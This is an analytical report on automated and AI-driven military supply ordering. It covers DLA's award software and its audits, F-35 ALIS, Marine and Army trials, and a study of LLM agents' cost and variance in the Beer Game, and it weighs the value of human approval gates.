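The aviation centre in Richmond, Virginia, chose the most expensive purchases to review. Its sample for September 2010 covered awards between $83,828 and $99,999 and contained none from PACE. The centre in Philadelphia that buys medical supplies, clothing, food and construction equipment left the choice more open, but only 27 of the 671 awards it reviewed in 50 reports came from PACE.

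The Columbus centre reviewed PACE awards every month, but its method was poor. Its analyst compared unit prices without adjusting for quantity, although alternators usually cost more apiece in an order of ten than in an order of a thousand. By this method, PACE's awards for land equipment in December 2008 cost $582,638, or 80 per cent, more than comparable purchases. In March 2010, the excess for maritime items was $431,125, or 54 per cent.

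The auditors thought these numbers were probably wrong. They were more troubled that the Columbus reviewers still concluded that there was "no significant overpricing" and proposed no corrections, even for awards they had classed as unreasonable. The reviewers should have either acted on the 80 per cent excess or, if they did not believe it, fixed the comparison.

A supervisor told the auditors that staff discussed the results informally with the buyers responsible. That may help when a person has made a poor purchase, but a fully automated award has no buyer to talk to. Someone has to report the problem to the people who maintain the program, and the Columbus reviews included no formal way to do that.

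DLA agreed to include a representative sample of automated awards in the monthly reviews and to examine its automated purchasing systems twice a year, beginning in April 2012. The auditors also wanted the samples to cover both fully automated awards and those that PACE had referred to a buyer. They wanted DLA to stop contracting officers from reviewing awards they were responsible for.

### Urgent orders that waited in the queue

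DLA kept people in charge of its most urgent purchases because it considered them faster than PACE, even though speed is the usual reason for removing human approval. It sent requests with the top priority code, 01, for items not in stock to emergency buyers, along with some requests coded 02 and 03, mostly for aviation. It left the other 02 and 03 requests in PACE because it worried it had too few emergency buyers to handle them.

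The inspector general had delivery dates for 15,462 of those remaining requests. On average, PACE took 23 days to award a contract, and the goods arrived 75 or 76 days after the request (both figures appear in the audit). Fourteen of the 23 days could be the normal period for quotes. Even if PACE had awarded the contract on the day of the request, the unit would still have waited more than seven weeks for the supplier to deliver. A person might have shortened the delivery time by looking for a supplier with the goods in stock.

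The delays look worse in individual cases than in the averages. A unit asked for 40 medical headlamps on 1 November 2007 under priority 02. DLA awarded the $1,389 contract 84 days later, and the headlamps arrived ten days after that. DLA took 73 days to award a $1,894 contract for another priority 02 request, for 360 elastic bandages for hand and foot injuries. Both purchases were small enough for the three-day process, so the ordinary quoting period can't explain the delays.

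DLA replied that it had found legitimate reasons for the apparent delays in the cases the auditors mentioned, but it did not give those reasons. It agreed to study what would happen if it treated all 02 and 03 requests as urgently as 01 requests. The auditors believed that the delays could have harmed combat missions but did not document any mission that was harmed. They also gave no average time for emergency buyers handling similar orders, so it is hard to tell how much time a person would have saved.

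### What software may award in 2026

DLA still buys this way, now for larger purchases. The rules for suppliers are in the Defense Logistics Agency's *DLA Master Solicitation for Automated Simplified Acquisitions* (2026), which the agency revised for the 105th time on 20 May. DLA now calls the software its Automated Evaluation program and uses it for purchases up to the simplified acquisition threshold, normally $350,000. PACE's limit was $100,000. The new program could be used for an order of 800 alternators, at $320,000, but not for DLA's order of 1,000.

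As with PACE, the program considers only quotes that comply exactly with the solicitation. It excludes a quote from the automated competition if the supplier offers an alternative product, changes the packaging or quantity, or writes anything under "remarks". Some differences that a buyer might care about do not count as exceptions, such as offering reconditioned or government surplus goods or a delivery date later than DLA requested.

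The program ranks the remaining quotes on price alone. It makes a few fixed adjustments, such as adding $200 to an offer of unused government surplus, and ignores discounts for larger quantities. It breaks ties by preferring, in order, American goods over qualifying foreign goods, a small business over a large one, the shorter delivery time, and the earlier quote.

Delivery time therefore matters only in a tie. If one dealer offers 100 alternators at $400 each in 20 days, and another offers them at $399 each in 200 days, the program ranks the second dealer first because its total price is $100 lower. DLA also uses a price test and other automated filters, which might stop some awards like this. A contracting officer weighs delivery and past performance alongside price, and must also consider the Pentagon's risk ratings for the item, the price and the supplier. An officer comparing these two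 quotes could easily choose the first dealer.

The program can award small purchases before the deadline for quotes. At 3 p.m. on the third business day after DLA issues a solicitation, it checks for quotes within the micro-purchase threshold, normally $15,000. It checks again each day until the deadline and can make an award each time. PACE's equivalent process had a $3,000 limit. A quote below the threshold can win early even if DLA expected the purchase to cost more, so a supplier who waits until the deadline to offer a better price may lose the contract to an earlier quote. DLA advises suppliers to quote as quickly as possible.

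For other purchases, the program can conduct a simple negotiation. It extends the deadline by three business days and emails the suppliers in the competitive range, inviting them to revise their quotes. It does not write a different argument to each supplier, as an AI agent could.

A contracting officer must evaluate the quotes and award the contract by hand if the solicitation requires a first-article test, in which someone tests an initial sample before the supplier makes the rest, or a production lot test, which checks samples from a batch. These exclusions depend on the risk of a defective part rather than its price. Software may therefore award a $320,000 order for familiar alternators without human review, while a cheap valve that needs a first-article test goes to a contracting officer.

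DLA also excludes quotes from both automated and manual awards if the firm registered on the website within the past 60 days and submits far more quotes than new firms usually do. This presumably guards against firms that flood the system with bids they can't honour. Rule-based software can therefore cope with some abuse, once someone has seen the pattern and written a rule for it.

The program can also award standing contracts. Under an automated indefinite-delivery contract, DLA promises to buy a minimum quantity and can issue delivery orders to replenish its stock during the contract's life. Because software can choose the supplier for the whole contract, one bad choice could affect many deliveries.

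The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) has separate rules for ordering officers, whom contracting officers may appoint to place orders under existing contracts. The agency's *Subpart 1.6* (2022) requires ordering officers to be DLA employees who have completed set courses. They may not delegate their authority, and they must give the contracting officer a list of their orders each month. An AI agent could not meet these conditions, though it might prepare an order for an ordering officer to place.

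### Who can take an item out of the automated process?

*Part 13* of the Defense Logistics Agency's acquisition directive makes every item a candidate for automated solicitation unless a rule excludes it. The directive excludes services, items without a national stock number (the military's catalogue number), and goods that the agency buys through delivery orders on existing indefinite-delivery contracts. The software's specifications contain the detailed criteria for excluding items from automated evaluation or award.

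The Procurement Process Owner, the official in charge of DLA's buying process, must approve changes to what the software can exclude. The head of the contracting activity, one of five senior officials who run DLA's buying organisations, decides whether to exclude a particular purchase request or material, and sends that decision to a division chief at headquarters for entry into the system. Each organisation must record a reason for each of these exclusions and report them monthly.

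A buyer who distrusts a new source of alternators therefore can't take the next order out of the queue without persuading the head of contracting or, as DLA generally allows, that official's delegate. This creates a record and prevents staff from pulling out orders to favour a supplier. It also makes automation the default, because DLA staff have to justify bringing a person back in but don't have to justify automation item by item.

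That default suits an agency with millions of mostly routine items, but it depends on reviews that find the items where it is going wrong. The January 2026 edition of the Defense Logistics Agency's *Defense Logistics Acquisition Directive (DLAD)* still requires such reviews as part of a programme of internal controls for automated procurement. The programme covers the software's results, its logic for judging prices and suppliers, price trends, and reviews of automated award files. It also covers the training and documentation of contracting officers, which suggests that DLA may still rely on the advance consent it defended in 2012. The directive is not evidence that the required reviews catch more than the old Columbus reviews did.

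### Ten thousand orders a day

In November 2025, DLA's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, told a conference that the agency handled "about 10,000 automated contract orders per day" (Nextgov, *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says*, 2025). In fiscal year 2010, PACE made 203,311 awards of every type, or about 560 a day.

The two numbers measure different things. Roberts did not define an automated contract order, and his total could include delivery orders under contracts that people had already signed, as well as orders that software starts and a buyer finishes. He then asked how DLA could keep orders automated "without having to kick out for a human to go and fix it", so people evidently still step in on some orders. The number of fully automated awards could be far below 10,000 a day, and applying PACE's old share of 62 per cent would be guesswork.

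Whether his goal of fewer referrals is a good one depends on how DLA reaches it. If orders fail because the catalogue has the wrong part number or an out-of-date price, correcting the data would spare buyers pointless work. DLA could also cut referrals by widening the price margin, but then fewer doubtful prices would reach a buyer. Under PACE, most referrals went to a second-look buyer, usually because of doubts about the price, and human review was useful in those cases.

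Roberts also told the conference that DLA had focused its AI investment on "deterministic models", which always give the same output for the same input. This would preserve a feature that made it possible to audit PACE. The inspector general's staff could apply the written rules to a past request and check whether PACE had followed them. DLA's AI agents are a separate development, and an auditor could not test an agent in quite the same way, because its instructions do not determine each step.

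Human approval of every order would take much more work now than in 2010. At two minutes each, approving 10,000 orders a day would occupy about 42 people for a full eight-hour day. DLA could probably find 42 people, but each would have to approve an order every two minutes all day.

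## Where have sensor-triggered orders and AI supply agents been tried?

Armed forces have tried most steps of an automatic supply chain separately. Some vehicles report their own faults, some software forecasts which parts a unit will need, and some programs compare ways of supplying a whole region. The US Defense Logistics Agency's automated award software buys without a person, but it starts from a purchase request rather than a sensor reading. No confirmed public account describes a complete system in which a sensor reading leads an AI agent to place a military order without human approval.

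### UltraLog's simulated supply chain

In the 1990s, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started building networks of software agents for supply planning, and it continued from 2001 in a programme called UltraLog. Each agent represented a real organisation, such as a tank battalion, a depot or DLA. The agents followed written rules and, unlike today's AI agents, had no AI model inside them.

When the network received an order to deploy, the battalion's agent calculated how much fuel and ammunition the battalion would use and sent that requirement to the supplying unit's agent. That agent compared the requirement with its unit's projected stock and, if it projected a shortfall, sent a refill request further up the supply chain. When something changed, such as a ship arriving late, the affected agents revised their plans.

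Nobody approved each of these requests or needed to, because the deployment was simulated and no depot shipped anything. UltraLog was a research trial that mainly tested whether the network could survive an attack. DARPA's target was for the network to lose no more than 20 per cent of its capability and 30 per cent of its performance when it lost up to 45 per cent of its computing infrastructure, over a period representing 180 days of operations.

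Those measures compare a damaged network with an undamaged one, so they would miss an error that affects both. If the battalion's agent assumed twice the real fuel consumption, the plan could survive every attack and still send twice the fuel the battalion needed.

The constant replanning would also have made approval awkward in a real operation, because the agents might revise a plan minutes after an officer approved it. The officer would have to approve either every revision or a range within which the agents could revise freely.

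### The F-35's automatic maintenance

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, put a similar idea into service with the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS). The name is an analogy to the autonomic nervous system, which keeps the heart beating without conscious thought.

In the design, the aircraft's sensors detect a fault, and onboard software works out which component has probably failed. ALIS receives the report, opens a work order for the mechanics, and starts the request for a replacement from a pool of parts that the F-35's operators share. Ideally, the part would be on its way before the aircraft landed.

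In practice, people had to do much of the work by hand because they could not trust the data. The Pentagon's operational test office repeatedly reported that the aircraft's diagnostics produced far more false alarms than the programme's requirements allowed. If every alarm had automatically triggered an order, squadrons would have ordered replacements for parts that worked.

Many F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining life, which ALIS checks before it treats an aircraft as fit to fly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in March 2020 that these records were often missing, wrong or corrupt. ALIS sometimes signalled that an aircraft should stay on the ground when mechanics knew it was safe, and squadron leaders sometimes decided to fly it anyway. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000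 hours a year on extra tasks and workarounds, equivalent to about 22 full-time workers.

The squadron leaders could overrule ALIS because they could inspect the aircraft and talk to the mechanics who had worked on it. An official approving parts orders remotely would have seen only the faulty record, so human approval would have helped much less, even though a person would still have been "in the loop".

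Another GAO finding, from 2019, concerns the stock that such a system orders from. The Pentagon had bought packs of spare parts years ahead for deployments, but the aircraft changed in the meantime, and 44 per cent of the parts in one Marine Corps pack did not fit the aircraft the Marines took with them. A person approving that purchase would probably have found nothing wrong, because the list was right when the Pentagon drew it up.

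In 2023 GAO reported that contractors had lost more than a million F-35 spare parts, worth over $85 million, since 2018. The programme office had reviewed fewer than 2 per cent of those losses. Lost parts that remain on the books cause the opposite mistake to the battalion's faulty oil meter. They make the inventory position look healthy, so a reorder rule places no order when it should. An approval gate cannot catch this mistake because there is no order to review.

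The Pentagon announced in 2020 that it would replace ALIS with a system called ODIN. ALIS was deployed across several countries, so its record is more informative than any trial. The auditors measured extra work, missing parts and grounded aircraft, but they did not compare orders that people had approved with orders that software had sent alone.

### Are DLA's "agentic-AI bots" really AI agents?

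*'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported in September 2026 that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were "already running autonomously" at the agency, citing its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts. The evidence points to a more modest deployment than nearly 200 AI agents that can order supplies, which would be by far the largest known deployment of its kind.

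Ten months earlier, *LEAD-ing the future of logistics* (Molinaro, 2025) gave almost the same number for a much older technology, reporting that DLA was running "nearly 200 automations" built with robotic process automation, which is scripted office software. DLA had 82 of these bots in May 2020, according to FedScoop's *For the Defense Logistics Agency, it's all about the RPAs*, and later more than 120, according to ExecutiveGov's *DLA uses bots to automate processes*.

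DLA also planned to increase the number of scripted bots by 20 per cent a year, which would have taken it from just under 200 in November 2025 to roughly 230 by September 2026. The new claim of nearly 200 is lower than the old programme alone should have reached, so it is hard to believe that DLA had built 200 AI agents as well. Roberts was most likely counting the same bots under a newer name, perhaps after adding AI to some of them.

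No DLA statement confirms that inference. The number is weak evidence for it, because DLA has also used it for the nearly 200 ideas for using AI that its staff submitted after a 2024 hackathon, according to GovCIO Media's *Agencies Use AI to Boost Efficiency, Cybersecurity Under White House Mandates*.

The timing of DLA's other statements fits the modest reading better. In March, in the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), Roberts said that "there is going to be" a digital employee and described it as an assistant to the staff. In August, Goulait's *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations* (2026) quoted Major General Stephanie Howard, the director of a new DLA modernisation centre, who was still asking staff to picture agents that run in the background and "flag things to focus on". Her deputy said that agentic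 AI had proven its worth but gave no example of an agent doing supply work. For both Howard's description and the September claim to be accurate, DLA would have had to build nearly 200 agents very quickly or with little publicity.

DLA also seems to use "agentic" loosely. The GovCIO Media article describes a plan to use agentic AI to combine about 24 systems into chatbots that would cut customers' waiting times. A chatbot that looks up delivery dates across those systems may well be an AI agent, but it doesn't decide how many parts to buy.

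### What the bots do all day

*Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) gives the best account of the bots' work, at the DLA organisation in Richmond and Columbus that buys weapon parts. Staff there, whom DLA calls "citizen developers", learn to write bots for tasks they know. They map the existing process, interview the people who do it, and test each bot under good and bad conditions before using it.

The bots route referrals, write reports, notify suppliers, fetch proof of delivery and tidy up records after DLA has awarded a contract. During the period covered by the team's award, they handled more than 75,000 records in 20 kinds of task and saved about 18,000 hours, or roughly 14 minutes per record. Skelton does not list placing orders among their tasks, though bots in DLA's other organisations might do so.

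DLA estimates that its automations save 300,000 hours a year across the agency. That is about 1,500 hours per bot, somewhat less than one person's working year. The estimate does not count mistakes. Molinaro writes that some bots run around the clock "without human error", which is true in the narrow sense that a script never mistypes a number. But software also repeats a wrong rule every time, as PACE did with its loose price margin.

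A bot that cannot order supplies may still delay a unit's alternators by sending a referral to the wrong office. A wrongly cancelled order can also leave a truck without parts. In the March interview, Roberts said that DLA's customer portal would let units check and cancel orders themselves, alongside an AI assistant. A person at the unit would normally decide whether to cancel. If DLA later let an agent cancel orders on a unit's behalf, a rule that required approval only for new orders would not cover those cancellations.

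### An enabler that runs by itself

At a logistics conference in February 2026, Roberts said that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy and that the goal was to treat AI as a decision enabler, not a decision maker (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*).

This is compatible with bots "running autonomously" if they are mostly scripts, which can run all night without deciding anything important. It would be much harder to reconcile with an AI agent that chose quantities and suppliers and sent the orders. If the September bots do that, either DLA changed its policy within seven months or Roberts was describing a goal that DLA no longer followed.

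Another of his assurances, from the March interview, was that "AI is not going to be doing anything that we're already not doing." That would still allow an AI agent to award contracts without a person, because DLA's rule-based software already does so. The distinction between enabling decisions and making them is the better safeguard, but it was a remark at a conference and isn't binding.

At the same conference, Roberts told his audience not to wait for perfect data, because DLA already makes decisions with imperfect data. That is reasonable when a person reads an AI forecast alongside other evidence, but the experience of F-35 squadrons shows why it is a poor argument for letting software act on the forecast alone.

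In October 2026, DLA, which handles about 13 billion transactions a year, was still trying to establish a single authoritative source for its supply-chain data and to fix inconsistent practices (MeriTalk, 2026). It wants predictive analytics to "inform purchasing decisions" before shortages become urgent. Roberts said some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver.

Such long lead times magnify forecasting errors. If a forecast is too high by 10 parts a month and the lead time is three years, the reorder point is too high by 360 parts. A three-day wait for an approver, however, adds less than half a per cent to a lead time of two years, so the usual complaint that approval slows everything down has very little force for these parts.

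### The Marines' "logistics decision engine"

The Marine Corps has the best-documented current trial. To check whether a deployed unit has what it needs, a planner must search several databases and build a spreadsheet, which can take days. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing whether a platform called Manifest can gather the same data and compare possible plans within hours, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026).

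Manifest reads records made by people and other systems, including maintenance requests, stock levels and delivery times, but does no sensing itself. Its maker, Tagup, says it has loaded data on more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts. The software estimates how each plan would affect readiness, cost and risk, and users can ask it questions in plain language through an interface called Argus. Neither the Marines nor Tagup has described Manifest as placing orders. Marines choose the plan, and ordinary requisitions and contracts would follow.

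That is roughly level 3 on the ten-level scale. The planner makes a real choice, but like the sergeant's approval of the alternators, it depends on data that perhaps nobody has checked. If every plan assumed the same wrong delivery time, comparing them carefully would not reveal the mistake.

The Pacific test has no published results yet. Tagup says that in Marine medical logistics, Manifest cut purchasing costs by 25 per cent and the amount of material handled by 30 per cent without reducing readiness, but it has not published how it measured this. A unit with too much stock can buy less for a year by using up the surplus, but then has to start buying again. For example, a unit that normally spends $400,000 a year on medical supplies would spend 25 per cent less in a year when it used up $100,000 of surplus stock instead of replacing it. To show a lasting saving, Tagup would need figures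 for several years, preferably alongside those of a similar unit that did not use the software.

The Pacific work is funded on the scale of an experiment. According to Tagup, the contract change that pays for it is worth $2.1 million and comes from a programme that helps small firms turn their research into regular military purchases.

A Marine maintenance battalion in California has chosen the same software for a narrower decision. When an engine or transmission fails, the battalion can repair it, send it to a contractor or return it to a depot. Tagup says Manifest will forecast demand, repair time and cost for each route and recommend one. This is level 4, because a Marine makes the final choice. It is a better test of the software than planning for the whole Pacific, because the battalion will learn within months whether the repair-time forecasts were right. The battalion could also record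 how often Marines rejected the recommendation and whether they were right to do so. Those records would help in deciding whether routine cases still needed approval, but Tagup mentions no plan to collect them.

Another Marine project came closer to an AI agent that buys things. FedTech's *Digital Transformation Teams Are a Core Part of the Marines’ AI Strategy* (2026) describes a five-month fellowship run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which one project in the first class built AI agents "to automate significant portions of the acquisition process". Captain Christopher Clark, an AI lead for the Marines, called the class a "huge success" but gave no measurements. It is unclear which portions the agents automated or whether they were used on a live contract. This matters because committing money requires a contracting officer, while other acquisition work, such as drafting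 a market survey, does not.

### Army trials, and one Army story

The Army has mostly worked on predicting failures and shortages. In a trial that became public in 2017, its logistics data centre used IBM's Watson software to analyse sensor data from about 350 Stryker armoured vehicles and predict which ones would need maintenance. The software gave advice but did not place orders. Pentagon policy had called for predictive maintenance since the 2000s, but in December 2022 GAO found that the services had made only limited progress with it and did not consistently track its results.

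The newer Army systems work on a larger scale. Weapon System 360, an Army Materiel Command platform, combines data on supplies, repair parts and industrial capacity to project how ready each unit will be. According to DVIDS's *How Army Sustainment is shaping the future battlefield* (2026), the command's head, Lieutenant General Chris Mohan, said in June 2026 that commanders use it to look ahead. It has reportedly cut weeks of manual work to minutes, but the command gave no figure for how often the projections proved right.

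The Army is also using AI and robot boats for logistics in the Pacific (Hlad, 2026, *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics*). Robot boats keep people off dangerous resupply missions, but someone still has to decide what the boats should carry.

The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool is an attempt to do such planning for several services at once. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, launched it in August 2025 with DLA and the US commands for the Pacific and North America. In February 2026 it gave prototype contracts to Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs. The software is meant to forecast needs and help manage distribution weeks ahead in a major war (Jamison, 2026, *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts*). It would give planners several courses of action to choose from, as Manifest does for the Marines. There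 are no results so far.

The fullest description of a sensor-triggered order is a fictional scenario that opens an article by Paddock and Kilbride, the two officers who want sensors to replace wooden fuel sticks. In it, a Corporal Lee drives his truck back from a mission. Sensors read the truck's fault codes, and a local AI system diagnoses corrosion in a wheel speed sensor after repeated water crossings. The truck has a critical mission the next day, so the system searches regional stocks and battle-damaged vehicles for a usable part, then recommends an exchange.

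The officers write that "approval is routed and executed with minimal human mediation," but they don't explain who approves. The phrase could mean that an officer clicks "approve" on a phone, which would be level 5 on the automation scale. It could also mean that software applies the commander's rules and nobody checks the order, which would be level 7 or above. An army would have to settle which it wants before building such a system.

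The approval would also cover the price of a small part and the choice of which vehicle stays broken, since the repair takes a component from one vehicle to mend another. The system in the story ranks Lee's truck first because of the next day's mission, but another unit might have had plans for the damaged vehicle.

Later in the story, the AI detects that one supplier's wheel sensors keep failing after contact with water. Warnings go out to mechanics, parts move forward, and "contracting preferences" change to reflect the supplier's performance. A mistaken warning does little harm, but a supplier could lose its business over a change in preferences. The officers don't say whether a contracting officer would review that change.

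They call the story "only a slight embellishment" of existing technology, but their four-tank experiment suggests the gap is larger. The AI system that received the tanks' fault codes could only answer basic questions about how often faults occurred and what they meant, and write a short end-of-day summary. It did not diagnose a fault, search for a part or request one. The sensors, diagnosis, search and exchange may each be possible separately, but the experiment covered only the sensors.

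The table lists the American cases. Of these, only the F-35's system and DLA's bots both are in regular use and carry out steps in a process by themselves.

| Case | Status | What it sensed or read | What the software could do alone | Who approved | What anyone measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraLog | Research trial | Simulated needs and stocks | Create, pass on and revise simulated requests | Nobody approved each request | Survival of the network under attack |
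| F-35's ALIS | Deployment | Aircraft faults and parts records | Open work orders and start parts requests, by design | Mechanics and squadron leaders, often by workaround | Extra work, bad records and missing parts |
| DLA's scripted bots | Deployment | Records in office systems | Route, notify, report and tidy up | Staff who designed and tested the scripts | Hours saved and records handled |
| Manifest in the Pacific | Trial | Stock, maintenance and vendor records | Compare plans | Marine planners and commanders | No results yet |
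| Weapon System 360 | In use | Supply, parts and industrial data | Project unit readiness | Commanders decide what to do | Time saved |
| Four-tank experiment | Trial | Fault codes | Answer basic questions and write a summary | Nothing to approve | Whether the data could be moved |
| Corporal Lee's truck | Concept | Faults, conditions, tools and working hours | Diagnose, search and recommend an exchange | Unclear | Nothing |

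The trials measured time saved far more often than the quality of the decisions. A command can count hours immediately but may wait years to learn whether it bought the right parts. However, the hours saved do not help much in deciding whether to remove an approval gate. A command would need to know how many bad orders its approvers had stopped, how many good ones they had delayed, and what each had cost.

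### Ukraine and other countries

Ukraine has changed military ordering more than any other country at war, though people still place the orders. Since 2025 its brigades have been able to choose drones from government-backed online markets, and the state pays the suppliers. Under one scheme, units earn points for strikes they can prove with video, then spend the points on new equipment.

The drone camera that records the strike earning the points acts as something like a sensor in this scheme. Officials check the video before crediting the unit, and the unit then decides what to buy. Humans therefore give approval at two stages, though neither is quite the usual check on whether a unit needs the goods. The officials confirm that the strike happened, and the limited number of points keeps the unit from ordering too much. An army could apply the same idea to an AI agent by giving it a fixed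 budget of points. If the agent wasted them on tyres, its unit would go short, but the agent could not drain every other unit's supplies.

The scheme is a flawed way to distribute supplies because it rewards units for recent strikes. A brigade that has lost most of its drones may badly need new ones but have few points to spend.

In 2018 China's air force practised delivering supplies by drone with the commercial firms SF Express and JD.com. The public accounts of this trial do not show software deciding what the troops needed. The Chinese military may have gone much further since then without announcing it.

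Britain and Israel both fly the F-35. Britain has had to work with ALIS and its faulty records, while Israel arranged to maintain its aircraft more independently of the shared system. Israel gave up some of the convenience of a common parts chain, but made it less likely that an error in a foreign database would ground its aircraft in a war.

None of these countries has publicly confirmed an AI agent that places supply orders without human approval. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because armies have reason to keep such systems secret. A unit's supply orders can reveal where it is going and what it plans to do.

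## How reliable are AI agents at managing stock?

The best AI agents can now run a simulated supply chain more cheaply than most teams of students, but the same agent in the same situation may order a sensible amount one time and far too much the next. The public tests are almost all civilian, and they leave out much of what makes military supply difficult.

### How four extra alternators become 260

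In a chain of suppliers, small changes in demand can become large swings in orders further up. This is called the bullwhip effect.

Suppose a workshop uses 4 alternators a week. A battalion store, a brigade store and a depot each keep three weeks' stock, and each assumes that future weekly orders will match the latest week's. One week the workshop needs 8. The battalion store has to replace those 8 and raise its stock from 12 to 24, so it orders 20. The brigade store receives that order, and has to replace the 20 and raise its own stock from 12 to 60, so it orders 68. By the same reasoning, the depot orders 260.

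The next week the workshop needs 8 again and the battalion store orders 8. The brigade store now has far too many alternators and orders nothing, so demand at the depot collapses. Every store followed its rule, but the workshop's need had risen by only four alternators a week.

Business schools teach stock management with the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with AI agents. The four players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, each player decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers want. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a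 week, and a case that a player owes but can't yet deliver costs $1. Customers want 4 cases a week at first and then 8.

Each agent read a summary of its stock, its unfilled orders, the order it had just received, and its own last order and delivery, then replied with a number. The workshop's alternator agent would have a much broader job, in which it could pick the wrong part or argue with a supplier.

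### Agents against students

Long and colleagues compared the agents with 12 teams drawn from more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. They cite earlier research in which experienced managers did about as well as students at this game. The table gives total costs for the 20-week version. The median is calculated from the team results in the paper's appendix.

| Who placed the orders | Average cost with no extra help | Average cost with shared demand data and a budget limit |
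|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | $11,743 | Not reported |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | $7,093 | Not reported |
| Student teams, average | $3,207 | – |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | $2,142 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | $2,080 | $1,063 |
| Student teams, median | $1,735 | – |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | $728 | $652 |

The paper's claim that agents cut costs by up to 80 per cent compares the best agents' $652 with the students' average of $3,207. Four student teams did very badly, so the average doesn't represent a typical team. The best agents saved about 62 per cent against the median team and 6 per cent against the best team, which spent $695.50. GPT-5 mini with no extra help did worse than the median team. The agents' advantage is real, but much of it comes from avoiding the very poor results that some students had.

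Long and colleagues left one of those disasters, a team that spent $208,920, out of the average as an anomaly. The figure may have been a typing error. If it came from a real game, it was the same kind of rare, ruinous result that they warn about in agents.

The choice of model mattered most. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 per cent. Larger models did not always do better, and the lowest costs came from a very small model. (The paper's text calls it Qwen-3 4B, but its list of 20-week costs has Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.) Two other models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. None of these was among the strongest models available in late 2026, so the models an army could buy now would probably perform better than those in the study.

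### The same situation, a different order

The results were more worrying when the researchers ran the same game 30 times with the same demand and instructions. In a 25-week version, GPT-5 mini's total cost averaged $3,927, with a standard deviation of 45 per cent of that average, and its worst run cost $8,644. If 1,000 Army units each used such an agent, about 33 of them might have a result as bad as that worst run every half-year.

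Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". The retailer's orders barely differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences grew as the weeks went by, because an odd order in week 3 leaves odd stock levels for week 4. Richard and colleagues describe the same problem in agents for military command, where each output becomes the next input, so repeated trials of a single step reveal less than testers might hope.

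The swings remained even when the researchers held customer demand at 4 cases every week. Nothing outside the agents was changing, so their own choices caused the swings.

The researchers also worked out how fast such swings grow in a simplified supply chain. At each level, the variance of orders (the square of the standard deviation) grows by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

θ is the number of weeks of forecast demand that each level tries to cover, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order. With θ of 3 and λ of 0.2, Γ is 2.6. Over four levels the variance grows at least 46-fold, and the standard deviation nearly sevenfold.

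That is the ordinary bullwhip effect, which starts with customers. Agents add their own noise at every level. If each agent's choices have a variance of σ², then even with demand fixed, the variance of orders at level k is at least

2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)

With Γ still at 2.6, this comes to about 56σ² at the fourth level. If agents' choices typically vary by 2 cases, the orders reaching the factory would vary by about 15.

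Long delays make this much worse, because θ is usually the lead time plus one. For a part with a two-year lead time that a depot orders monthly, θ is 25 and Γ is almost 39. Some of DLA's weapon parts have longer lead times. The formulas assume that a level can place negative orders and that the agents' errors are independent of each other. The second assumption looks doubtful if the whole chain runs on one model, because copies of it may well make the same mistake in the same week.

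People's results also vary widely. The student teams' 20-week costs had a standard deviation of about 90 per cent of the average, even without the dropped team. But that figure compares different teams, and nobody measured how much one team's costs would vary if it played 30 times. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which AI agents reproduced the bullwhip effect, but their orders varied much less than people's. The two papers are compatible, because agents can be more consistent than people and still vary too much to manage a budget unsupervised.

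### What made the agents steadier

Long and colleagues found that taking the most common of several answers to each order did not help, whether they asked the models 10 times or 100. This should have removed most of the errors if they had been random. The researchers conclude that the models had no stable policy for managing stock. The models overreacted to unfilled orders or ignored goods already on the way, and asking again mostly reproduced the same poor reasoning.

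A spending limit and extra training both worked. The table covers the 25-week game, and its spending-limit figures are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
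| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B with extra training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The spending limit is more attractive for an army because ordinary software can enforce it on any model. But the researchers set it at twice total customer demand, which they knew because they had written it themselves, whereas a quartermaster does not know how much fighting there will be next month. If an offensive tripled the need for fuel, a limit of twice the expected amount would block orders for fuel that tanks needed. Long and colleagues accept that choosing the limit is itself a hard problem.

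The model trained by playing groups of simulated games. A program compared the costs that followed each weekly order with those that followed the same player's order in the same week of the other games, then adjusted the model to make the cheaper choices more likely. This worked when one shared model learned from all four roles. When the researchers trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. A brigade that trained an agent only on its own readiness record could have similar trouble.

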